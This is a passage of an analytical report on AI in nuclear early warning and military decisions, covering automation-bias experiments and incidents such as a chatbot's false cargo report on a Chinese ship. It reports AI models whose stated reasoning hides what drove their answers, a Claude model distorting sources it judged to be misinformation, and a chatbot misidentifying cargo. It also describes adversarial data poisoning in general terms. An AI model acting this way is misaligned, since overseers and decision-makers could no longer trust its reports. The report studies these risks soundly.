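An officer who cannot rely on a score could ask for the evidence behind it. Some of that evidence is easy to check. For example, a program that matches plumes could show the new brightness curve beside the closest one in its library, and a language model could link to the launch notice it found. Sánchez argues that every claim should have such a link, because the person who signs an assessment bears the consequences and needs something to check before signing.

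A working link does not guarantee that the source supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked whether the links in research reports by 14 language models worked, and whether the linked pages were relevant and supported the claims. In two leading models, the factual accuracy of citations fell by about 42% on average as the number of searches and other tool uses rose from 2 to 150. A longer search may therefore produce a more impressive report with less reliable citations, and no officer would have time to open 150 sources during an alarm.

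Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This can expose an obvious mistake, such as a wrong date or a misread unit. It is less useful for finding out why the model gave its answer, because the model may have reached that answer in a different way.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer by putting a hint in the question and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier experiment of this kind with two models from early 2025. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so an officer can't assume that a detailed explanation is an honest one.

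Another test is to remove a step from the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied this test to 16 models. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to the answer. In o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained specifically to reason, 74–88% were necessary on five of six tasks. Stated reasoning can therefore be informative, but its value varies widely between models.

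A model can also depart from its instructions while its reasoning looks responsible. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models had to relay what a source said. In about 65% of cases with one set of sources, a Claude model argued that the source was misinformation and then failed to relay it accurately. DeepSeek-V3 relayed the source faithfully in about 81% of cases. A model that summarised intelligence this way might tone down a report it considered implausible, and an officer who read only the summary would not know.

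Developers have published little that would help a defence ministry choose a model whose stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests for this.

### Deliberate deception

The rule of three applies only if failures occur at random. An adversary would look for failures and try to cause them at the worst moment. Even a program with a one-in-a-million failure rate in testing could therefore fail repeatedly against an opponent who knew its weakness. The adversary might aim to hide a real attack or to make a harmless event look like one.

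An adversary could corrupt the data a program learns from, which engineers call data poisoning, or the data it later receives. Coda Story describes a 2021 paper on simulated satellite images and research in which scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory made images with false vegetation. Shanahan warns that adversaries could also use fabricated recordings of leaders or tailored disinformation to manipulate the indicators that intelligence staff watch for signs of an attack. None of this shows that anyone has deceived a nuclear warning system.

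Shaw and colleagues suggest that several distinct models could vote on each warning. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, proposes training each model on different data, which would make it harder to poison them all. Neither measure would help much if every model read the same false feed. Butler and Finelli argue that engineers cannot assume that separately written programs fail independently, and cannot confirm it by testing when the required failure rate is very low. An infrared satellite and a radar with separate data links give better protection, because an adversary would have to deceive both consistently.

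### Before an alarm and during one

Engineers may have months to test a program, but an officer has only minutes to check its answer. In Blair's timeline, the warning teams report their confidence about three minutes after a satellite first detects the plume. If calls take one of those minutes, the officer has about two left.

| Question | What engineers can do beforehand | What an officer can do in two minutes |
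|---|---|---|
| How often is the program wrong on familiar data? | Run it on recordings kept out of its training | Look up the result |
| Are its confidence scores calibrated? | Compare scores with outcomes in many cases | Nothing, since one warning cannot show this |
| Is this missile or sensor new to the program? | List what the training data included | Check the list, if the missile type is known |
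| Is the data genuine? | Test the program with corrupted messages and test files | Call the sensor site and compare separate feeds |
| Does a cited report support the claim? | Check a large sample of links | Open one or two originals |
| Would the program recognise a large attack? | Test it on simulations | Nothing |

The officer's most useful checks bypass the program, like the comparison with direct sensor feeds that exposed the false alarm of November 1979. The program's output matters less when an officer can make such a comparison. But the officer has no quick way to confirm a conclusion that depends on a faint pattern across thousands of readings.

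An officer's prior knowledge of the system also matters. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), Petrov knew in 1983 that the Soviet warning system was new and relatively untested. An officer today would need a clear record of the program's tests and recent changes to make a similar judgement. Senior leaders may know even less. Shanahan warns that they might not realise AI had shaped the intelligence they received, and that there may be no time to ask in a real crisis.

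### The comparison with people and older software

Much of this criticism also applies to people and ordinary software. No officer has ever seen a nuclear attack on a warning display, and Breaking Defense notes that the lack of data is a problem for human analysts too. Butler and Finelli were writing about conventional software, not machine learning, and the Soviet program that mistook sunlight for missiles in 1983 was also conventional. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* says that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it is dependable enough.

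People are not clearly better at judging their own certainty, either. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 language models and one volunteer, who had a minute for each question and could use the internet. It measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where zero is perfect. The two best models scored 0.103 and the volunteer 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. One volunteer is a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that human confidence is more trustworthy.

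In the January 2025 debate, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that computers should do what they do best, such as recognising patterns and working out flight paths, so that people have more time to decide. This is reasonable for narrow tasks, where engineers have plenty of recordings and officers can check the answer against another sensor.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) describes the rule-based AI long used in early warning as predictable and transparent, because developers set its rules. This software can still be wrong, but engineers can often find the rule responsible, as they presumably did before rewriting the Soviet program. In a neural network, the cause of an error may be spread over millions of learned values. Engineers can retrain the network with more examples, but must then test it again, because the retraining may have changed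 its other answers.

Human errors also differ from one person to the next. When two officers at different command posts disagree about the same warning, their superiors at least know there is doubt. Copies of the same program will usually make the same mistake when given the same data.

The fairest test would compare a warning crew's performance with and without the program on the same recorded cases. Engineers could run this test now for ordinary false tracks, but they would have to simulate a large attack.

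## Why people defer to machine judgements, and when they do not

An officer who cannot check an AI program's assessment in the two minutes available must still accept or overrule it. Following a program that is usually right often makes sense. Automation bias means relying on a program more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a program's output despite good evidence that the program is reliable.

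Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong prompt despite available evidence that contradicts it, and an error of omission by failing to act because no prompt came. The table shows both kinds in missile warning, along with the errors that come from overruling a program that is right.

| AI's output | If it is wrong and the officer goes along | If it is right and the officer overrules it |
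|---|---|---|
| Confirms an attack | A false alarm goes up the chain (commission) | Staff dismiss a real attack |
| Dismisses a warning | Staff dismiss a real attack (commission) | A false alarm goes up the chain |
| Gives no alert | Nobody notices a real attack (omission) | Staff spend time on a harmless track |

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warned that users of automated early-warning systems could surrender their judgement to the system in a crisis, but also expected well-designed automation to give leaders more time. The evidence on how people actually behave comes mostly from flight simulators, hospitals and online surveys.

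### A simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the best-known experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring program that told them when to act. The researchers told this group that the program could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

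Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the full results. The program was right on 88 of the 100 events, gave no prompt on six and gave a wrong prompt on six. The table shows how many events the average student handled correctly. (The 6.0 follows from the other figures.)

| What the program did | Events | Correct with the program | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
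| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| **All events** | **100** | **88.7** | **83.7** |

Students who used the program missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students working alone. They also followed 65% of its wrong prompts, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong prompts.

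Yet the students with the program did better overall, so it helped if every error counts equally. If following a wrong prompt did more than about 2.3 times as much harm as any other error, they would have been better off without it. In missile warning, wrongly confirming an attack could do vastly more harm than mishandling a routine track, so a better average score is weak evidence that a system is safer.

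The students followed the program even when it was wrong, although they underestimated it. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

Professional pilots showed a similar gap between belief and behaviour. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots in one set of simulated flights shut down an engine after a false fire message. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. Asking warning officers whether they would check an AI's verdict may therefore be a poor way to predict whether they would do so in an alarm.

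### Why people stop checking

People who follow a wrong prompt may have discounted the contrary evidence or never looked at it. To find out which, Skitka gave 200 other students written scenarios set in an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power plant. Each scenario described what the computer and the gauges indicated and how reliable each was. Given both sources, the students showed no overall preference for the computer, so people in the simulator probably made errors because they didn't look at the contrary evidence.

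When a system has been reliable for a long time, checking it seems pointless. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on nuclear safety reviews, describes "learned carelessness", in which users stop scrutinising a system because its errors are rare. If a warning filter mislabelled one track in 10,000, then at the Space Force's 6,500 potential events a month, the whole workforce would see an error about every seven weeks, and one operator might see none for a year or more. That operator would learn from experience that checking is a waste of time. Stein adds that users also come to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong, when the system may be unable to detect the problem.

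A heavy workload or a short deadline makes it harder to check a program's output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as checking becomes harder. Supporters of AI in nuclear warning expect it to relieve this pressure by giving officers more time to think. In the flight simulator, however, students with the program found the work just as hard as students without it, and they were no better at keeping the symbol on the target.

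A second person may not help much either. Skitka repeated the simulator experiment with 48 pairs and 48 people working alone, all of whom had the program, and the pairs made no fewer errors. In the first experiment, students who felt that the program had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds. Several command posts receive the same missile warning, so staff at each could assume that someone elsewhere has checked it.

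Personal responsibility seems to protect people from relying too much on automation only if they feel it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that professional pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Accountability imposed by the researchers had no significant effect. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming signs that had not been there. A warning officer might likewise tell a conference call in good faith that the other sensors agreed when they had not.

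Stein warns that staff who leave routine reviews to AI will lose the skills they need to recognise its failures. For example, if software removed most false missile tracks, operators would get far less practice at telling false tracks from real ones.

Finally, an officer who overrules a correct warning may be blamed for a missed attack, whereas one who follows a wrong warning can blame the system. Strategic Command's rules for regional warning also favor accepting warnings, because they treat a missed missile as worse than a false report.

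Skitka's power-plant scenario suggests that people are also drawn to action when waiting looks dangerous. When one source recommended an emergency shutdown and the other did not, students tended to follow the one that recommended it, even if it was less reliable. The tendency was stronger when failing to act could release radiation. In the car scenario, the preference for action disappeared when stopping meant getting out in a dangerous neighbourhood. For missile warning, this suggests that people would be drawn more strongly to steps that seem to carry little risk, such as passing a warning to the next level, than to a launch.

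### Experiments on military decisions

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a simple military task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft with some or all of its features hidden belonged to their own forces or an adversary's. They then received advice said to come from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in training.

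Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the advice would have contradicted their first answer about half the time, so they probably changed their answer in nearly half of the disagreements. But they had little reason to trust their own judgement. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, and guessing would have given 2.5.

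Participants in the experiment followed an extensively tested human analyst more often than an equally tested AI, but preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training. Some of what looks like automation bias is therefore probably a general willingness to take advice. Switching after AI advice was about 3.5 percentage points more common in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both a shorter time limit and a more obscured aircraft, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from time pressure and how much from poor visibility.

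The predicted chance that people would switch their answer after AI advice was highest, at 25%, for those with a moderate background in AI. It was 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, switching was sometimes the right choice, so the lower rate among experts could also mean that they rejected good advice. The share of switches that corrected an error, rather than creating one, is a more useful measure. Among people who had done badly during practice, it rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

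An online experiment with 113 people, run for an undergraduate thesis, tested whether people defer to AI in nuclear decisions. Participants read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators, and had one minute and 45 seconds to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Two of the three groups also saw what they believed was an AI's assessment of the risk. In the last crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the supposed AI assessment gave a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a strike.

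| Group | Ordered a strike in the last crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been right in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious mistake earlier | 9.1% |

These percentages correspond to 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. If four people in the second group had answered differently, the gap between it and the group without AI would have halved. No group received the same assessment from a human expert, so the participants might have deferred just as much to a person.

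The student also put two older language models through the same crises. One of them, GPT-4, ordered a strike in none of ten runs without AI advice and in four of ten with it. This is a very small sample, but the result is a reason to be cautious about having one AI review another's verdict, because the reviewer may defer too.

### Rejecting a machine that is right

Doctors sometimes gain little from an AI that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) split 50 physicians into a group with access to GPT-4 and a group with only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. Physicians may have rejected good answers or failed to get them from the model.

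Later trials are more favourable to AI assistance. *AI Consilium*, a 2026 paper on medical second opinions, describes a trial from the same year in which physicians with AI made better diagnoses than those with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. Even so, the physicians working with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared.

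| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it. But when the AI was better than people at a task, the two together did worse than the AI alone. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. If so, officers would be worst at catching an AI's errors in the tasks where they most need its help, such as finding a faint pattern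 in thousands of readings.

False alarms are another common reason people reject a machine's judgement, according to a summary of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Missile warning systems produce so many, even after filtering, that an operator should expect any flagged track to be false. After months of false alarms, the operator may stop looking properly and dismiss a real launch that the software has correctly flagged.

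Long experience of handling warnings with an AI could lead staff to rely on it too much or too little. If the AI has a good record of dismissing false tracks, staff may accept its dismissal of a real one. If it has often raised false alarms, they may ignore a correct warning.

### What explanations change

An explanation could help people decide when to trust a program, or it could persuade them whether or not the program is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using science and mathematics problems too hard for most of their participants, who had finished high school. Each person saw eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong, and judged whether each was right. The five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation. In the table, the figures for wrong answers are calculated from the other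 two columns.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". That conclusion seems too strong for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only two. Showing arguments for and against an answer best protected people from accepting wrong ones. But each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so gaps of ten points or less could easily be due to chance.

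Specialists may get more from an explanation because they can check it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. Neither a diagnosis with little or no explanation nor a ranked list of five possible diagnoses significantly improved accuracy.

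The ranked list also led radiologists to accept more errors. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still gave that diagnosis in 63–80% of cases, compared with about 30% for those who saw the step-by-step reasoning. A list of alternatives may look balanced without giving any argument against the first choice.

Some of the benefit came from the model's higher accuracy rather than from the radiologists' use of the explanation. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant advantage for the step-by-step version in cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

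Other evidence is less encouraging. Stein describes a large trial in which accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also explained its output, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, and the improvement was not significant. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that explaining the AI's output or showing its confidence made no significant difference on average.

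These results may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. In missile warning, a program meets that condition if it shows an officer the original notice of a research launch. A fluent paragraph on why an adversary might be attacking does not make the program's verdict easier to check, and could make a wrong one more convincing.

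### Experience and training

Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but even very experienced specialists still follow some of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

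| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a supervisor who looked only at those cases could not have told who would catch the AI's mistakes. The same problem would arise at a warning post where the software was nearly always right.

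Training can reduce some errors. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59 wrong prompts out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. This training did not help them notice events that the program had missed. Telling students that they must verify every prompt made no significant difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to the screen.

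Direct experience of failure may work better than a warning. Stein reports that aviation training is more effective when operators face deliberate failures of the automation than when instructors only tell them that it can fail. In the nuclear experiment, one earlier mistake by the AI was similarly enough to reduce strikes to the level of the group without AI. But the AI was also wrong in the final crisis, so any distrust of it would have looked like good judgement. A fairer test would include a crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading. Petrov's distrust of a new satellite system served him well in 1983 but would have been dangerous in a real attack.

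Automation bias does not appear everywhere. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which researchers looked for signs that physicians were uncritically adopting a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish these physicians' clinical notes from those of physicians without the chatbot. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored useful advice.

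### Selective trust in a nuclear crisis

The European Leadership Network, a group of political and security figures, held a workshop on how advisers might treat AI in a nuclear crisis. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes the results. Military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through the same simulated crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, the second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption, and the third also included automated warnings about where bias might arise.

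Participants thought people would trust AI selectively, accepting its output when it matched what they already believed and setting it aside when it did not. But they thought people who were unsure of themselves might rely on it heavily. One participant said of the simulation's AI, "It confirmed what we were already thinking."

Selective trust would be especially harmful when an AI is used to check warnings. Suppose a leader in a crisis already expects an attack, accepts the AI's confirmations and ignores its rejections. The AI could then raise the leader's estimate of the danger but never lower it. In the earlier worked example, an independent AI's rejection during a crisis should cut the estimated chance of attack from 50% to 1%, but this leader would get none of that benefit. Participants also worried about the opposite problem, that a low estimate of the risk of war could tempt leaders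 into bolder moves.

Rank could make a wrong verdict harder to challenge. Participants noted that groups tended to follow whoever spoke with confidence, and that it became socially harder to object once the group had tentatively agreed. If a commander had already endorsed the AI's verdict, a junior officer with doubts would have to contradict both. Participants also expected leaders to fear under-reacting to a real threat more than over-reacting to a false one. Leaders would then accept an AI's verdict more easily if it confirmed a threat than if it rejected one.

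The workshop is better evidence of how bias might arise than of how common it is. Pogrebna and Paul report reflections, but not how often anyone followed or rejected the AI. The organisers had also asked participants to look for bias. Every group played the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain some of the differences between the rounds.

### From volunteers to officers and heads of state

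Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that relatively junior personnel would identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to differ from other people on this task. This is hard to accept because the volunteers did little better than chance in practice. Trained personnel should be more accurate and have better reasons to trust their own judgement, but the studies of pilots and radiologists suggest that training would probably not make warning officers immune to over-reliance.

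Experiments on lay volunteers are most useful for comparing conditions, such as an AI with and without an earlier failure. They can't show how often officers would make a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The share of volunteers who ordered a strike, 31.4%, is therefore not an estimate of how likely a president would be to order one.

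Higher stakes could change behaviour in either direction. Officers might check more carefully if millions of lives depended on the answer, and leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under far greater stress and might have years of good experience with the program, whereas the volunteers in the nuclear experiment faced only four crises. The machines in these experiments were also often wrong, from 12% of the time in the flight simulator to half in the study of explanations. A program fit for missile warning would fail much less often, so its users would get far less practice at catching its errors.

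None of these experiments tested a head of state, who would probably hear a commander's assessment rather than see the program's output. That assessment might include the AI's judgement without the commander mentioning it. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who had done well during practice were less likely than those who had done badly to follow AI advice, but both groups followed an extensively tested human analyst about 24% of the time. If the same holds for leaders, they could be more likely to accept an AI's mistake from a trusted officer than from a screen.

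## Military cases of misplaced trust in machine output

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an AI error that reached commanders in an ordinary intelligence report. Earlier in the same war, an American missile hit a school that US records still listed as a naval facility, though it is unclear whether AI played any part in the strike. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq and Kuwait shot down two friendly aircraft after their software misclassified the planes as missiles. None of these cases involved nuclear warning.

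### The report on a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on four anonymous sources.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest summary. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined this with public information and classified intercepts, and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

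Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials found the error. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that two of CNN's sources also described armed personnel preparing to board.

Each step made it harder for the next person to see a reason for doubt. The right-hand column of the table is partly inference, but Schuler also observes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like conventional intelligence.

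| Step | What the next person could no longer easily see |
|---|---|
| The analyst gave the chatbot intelligence about the manifest | How much the manifest revealed about the cargo |
| The chatbot combined it with public information and intercepts | Which source, if any, pointed to nuclear components |
| AI put the answer into the standard format | That the conclusion came from a chatbot |
| The analyst circulated the report | That the whole report depended on one person's query |
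| Forces prepared to board | That nobody had yet examined the report closely |

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a vague entry in a ship's manifest refers to a certain machine part, and a 50% chance that such a part is meant for a weapons programme. The chance that both are true is 30%. If the report states only that the ship is carrying weapons components, a commander cannot tell from it that the chance was 30%.

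Using AI for the layout probably removed the most useful warning sign, though it may have seemed harmless because it added no new claims. A commander who saw a chatbot's answer would have had an obvious reason to ask for the original intelligence. Automation bias may explain why the analyst accepted the answer. It explains the commanders' behaviour less well, because they trusted a normally reliable type of document and apparently did not know that a machine had produced the answer.

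Shortly before the planned boarding, officials re-examined the report and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation. It is unclear what prompted them to check. The procedure worked, though very late, if commanders always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship. But if the check happened only because one officer was suspicious, the same error could easily get through next time.

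CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to judge how bad the chatbot's mistake was. The chatbot may have invented the components, or it may have misidentified a real item, such as industrial equipment with both civilian and military uses. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, which is plausible, but the known facts don't confirm it.

It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. This may matter less than it seems, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones with cosmetic changes.

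One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement of what China would have done. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors found none, and the result was a diplomatic row. But China had agreed to that inspection, and an armed boarding during a war would have been far more dangerous. The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence staff could make this kind of mistake long before chatbots existed.

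Official responses have added little. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. A Defense Department official quoted in Ornedo's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (2026) declined to comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning".

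Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, gathered reactions from analysts rather than officials for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. One of them, Tian Feng, recommended the traditional practice of checking information against multiple sources. This is sound advice, but the chatbot had already drawn on several kinds of source. Checking again would have helped only if someone had read each source separately and asked whether it supported the conclusion.

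CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, and that different parts of the military use different AI tools and have no single standard for verifying the output. Nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports were right, so the episode cannot show how often such errors occur.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign, a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, south-eastern Iran. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

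Published death tolls differ:

- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children.
- Alaska Native News' *Five Months After US Bombing of Iranian Elementary School* (2026) gives more than 150 schoolchildren and over a dozen teachers.
- Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives more than 170 people, most of them children.
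- The Iranian state broadcaster gives 168 civilians, in Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026).

The last three are broadly consistent with a total of about 170. The number of children is less certain.

The best-documented cause is outdated intelligence. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder, investigators found that the United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. They also found that an analyst had recorded changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database, and commanders never saw the analyst's note. *The New York Times* reported that the imagery was seven years old.

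This weakness was long-standing. The target database dates from the 1980s, still relies heavily on manual entries, and has never been connected to at least two other intelligence databases. Its automated replacement is years late. The GAO had pointed out deficiencies in 2020.

AI's part is much less clear. The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Palantir had added Anthropic's Claude model to it. The combined system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder.

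According to Klare, a preliminary Central Command assessment found that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to "human error in wartime". Klare concludes that AI's role is unclear.

The two official accounts could both be true. If the database listed the school as a naval facility, Maven could have suggested it as a target even if the software worked correctly. Investigators could settle the question only by publishing whether Maven proposed the school or planners had already selected it, which records the program used, and whether the people who approved the strike knew how old the images were.

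Whatever part AI played, the repeated human reviews were a weak safeguard because they did not add the information that mattered. A program that read only the same outdated record would also have approved the target. A program would be more useful if it compared the record with a separate source. Some targeting experts suggest automatically checking records against public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. AI used this way might have caught the error.

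The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone used it here, though a former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

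The pace of the war made careful review harder. A thousand suggestions in a day is one every 86 seconds. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If vetting each target took two hours (an invented figure), 340 targets would occupy 85 analysts for an eight-hour shift. But planners had presumably prepared many of the targets before the war, and the analyst's note had been available for more than six years, so lack of time on the day can't explain why nobody had acted on it.

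The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mislocating a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its old address.

Investigators began interviewing service members after an inquiry into Minab opened in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also relays a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called for publication of the findings on 13 July, and the Pentagon had still not published any by the end of that month.

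In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cited officials involved in the internal investigation as saying that the military knew within hours that it was responsible. Press TV is Iranian state media and has an obvious interest in the story, but a series of preventable failures is consistent with what the *Los Angeles Times* found.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

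Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar. Its software classifies them as aircraft or types of missile, partly from their speed and flight path. Depending on the mode, either a crew decides whether to fire or the system fires automatically. Official reviews of its performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq are much more detailed than anything published about the ship or the school.

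On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. According to the board of inquiry findings that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the battery's software had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered such missiles from around the world, but the board thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had lost power.

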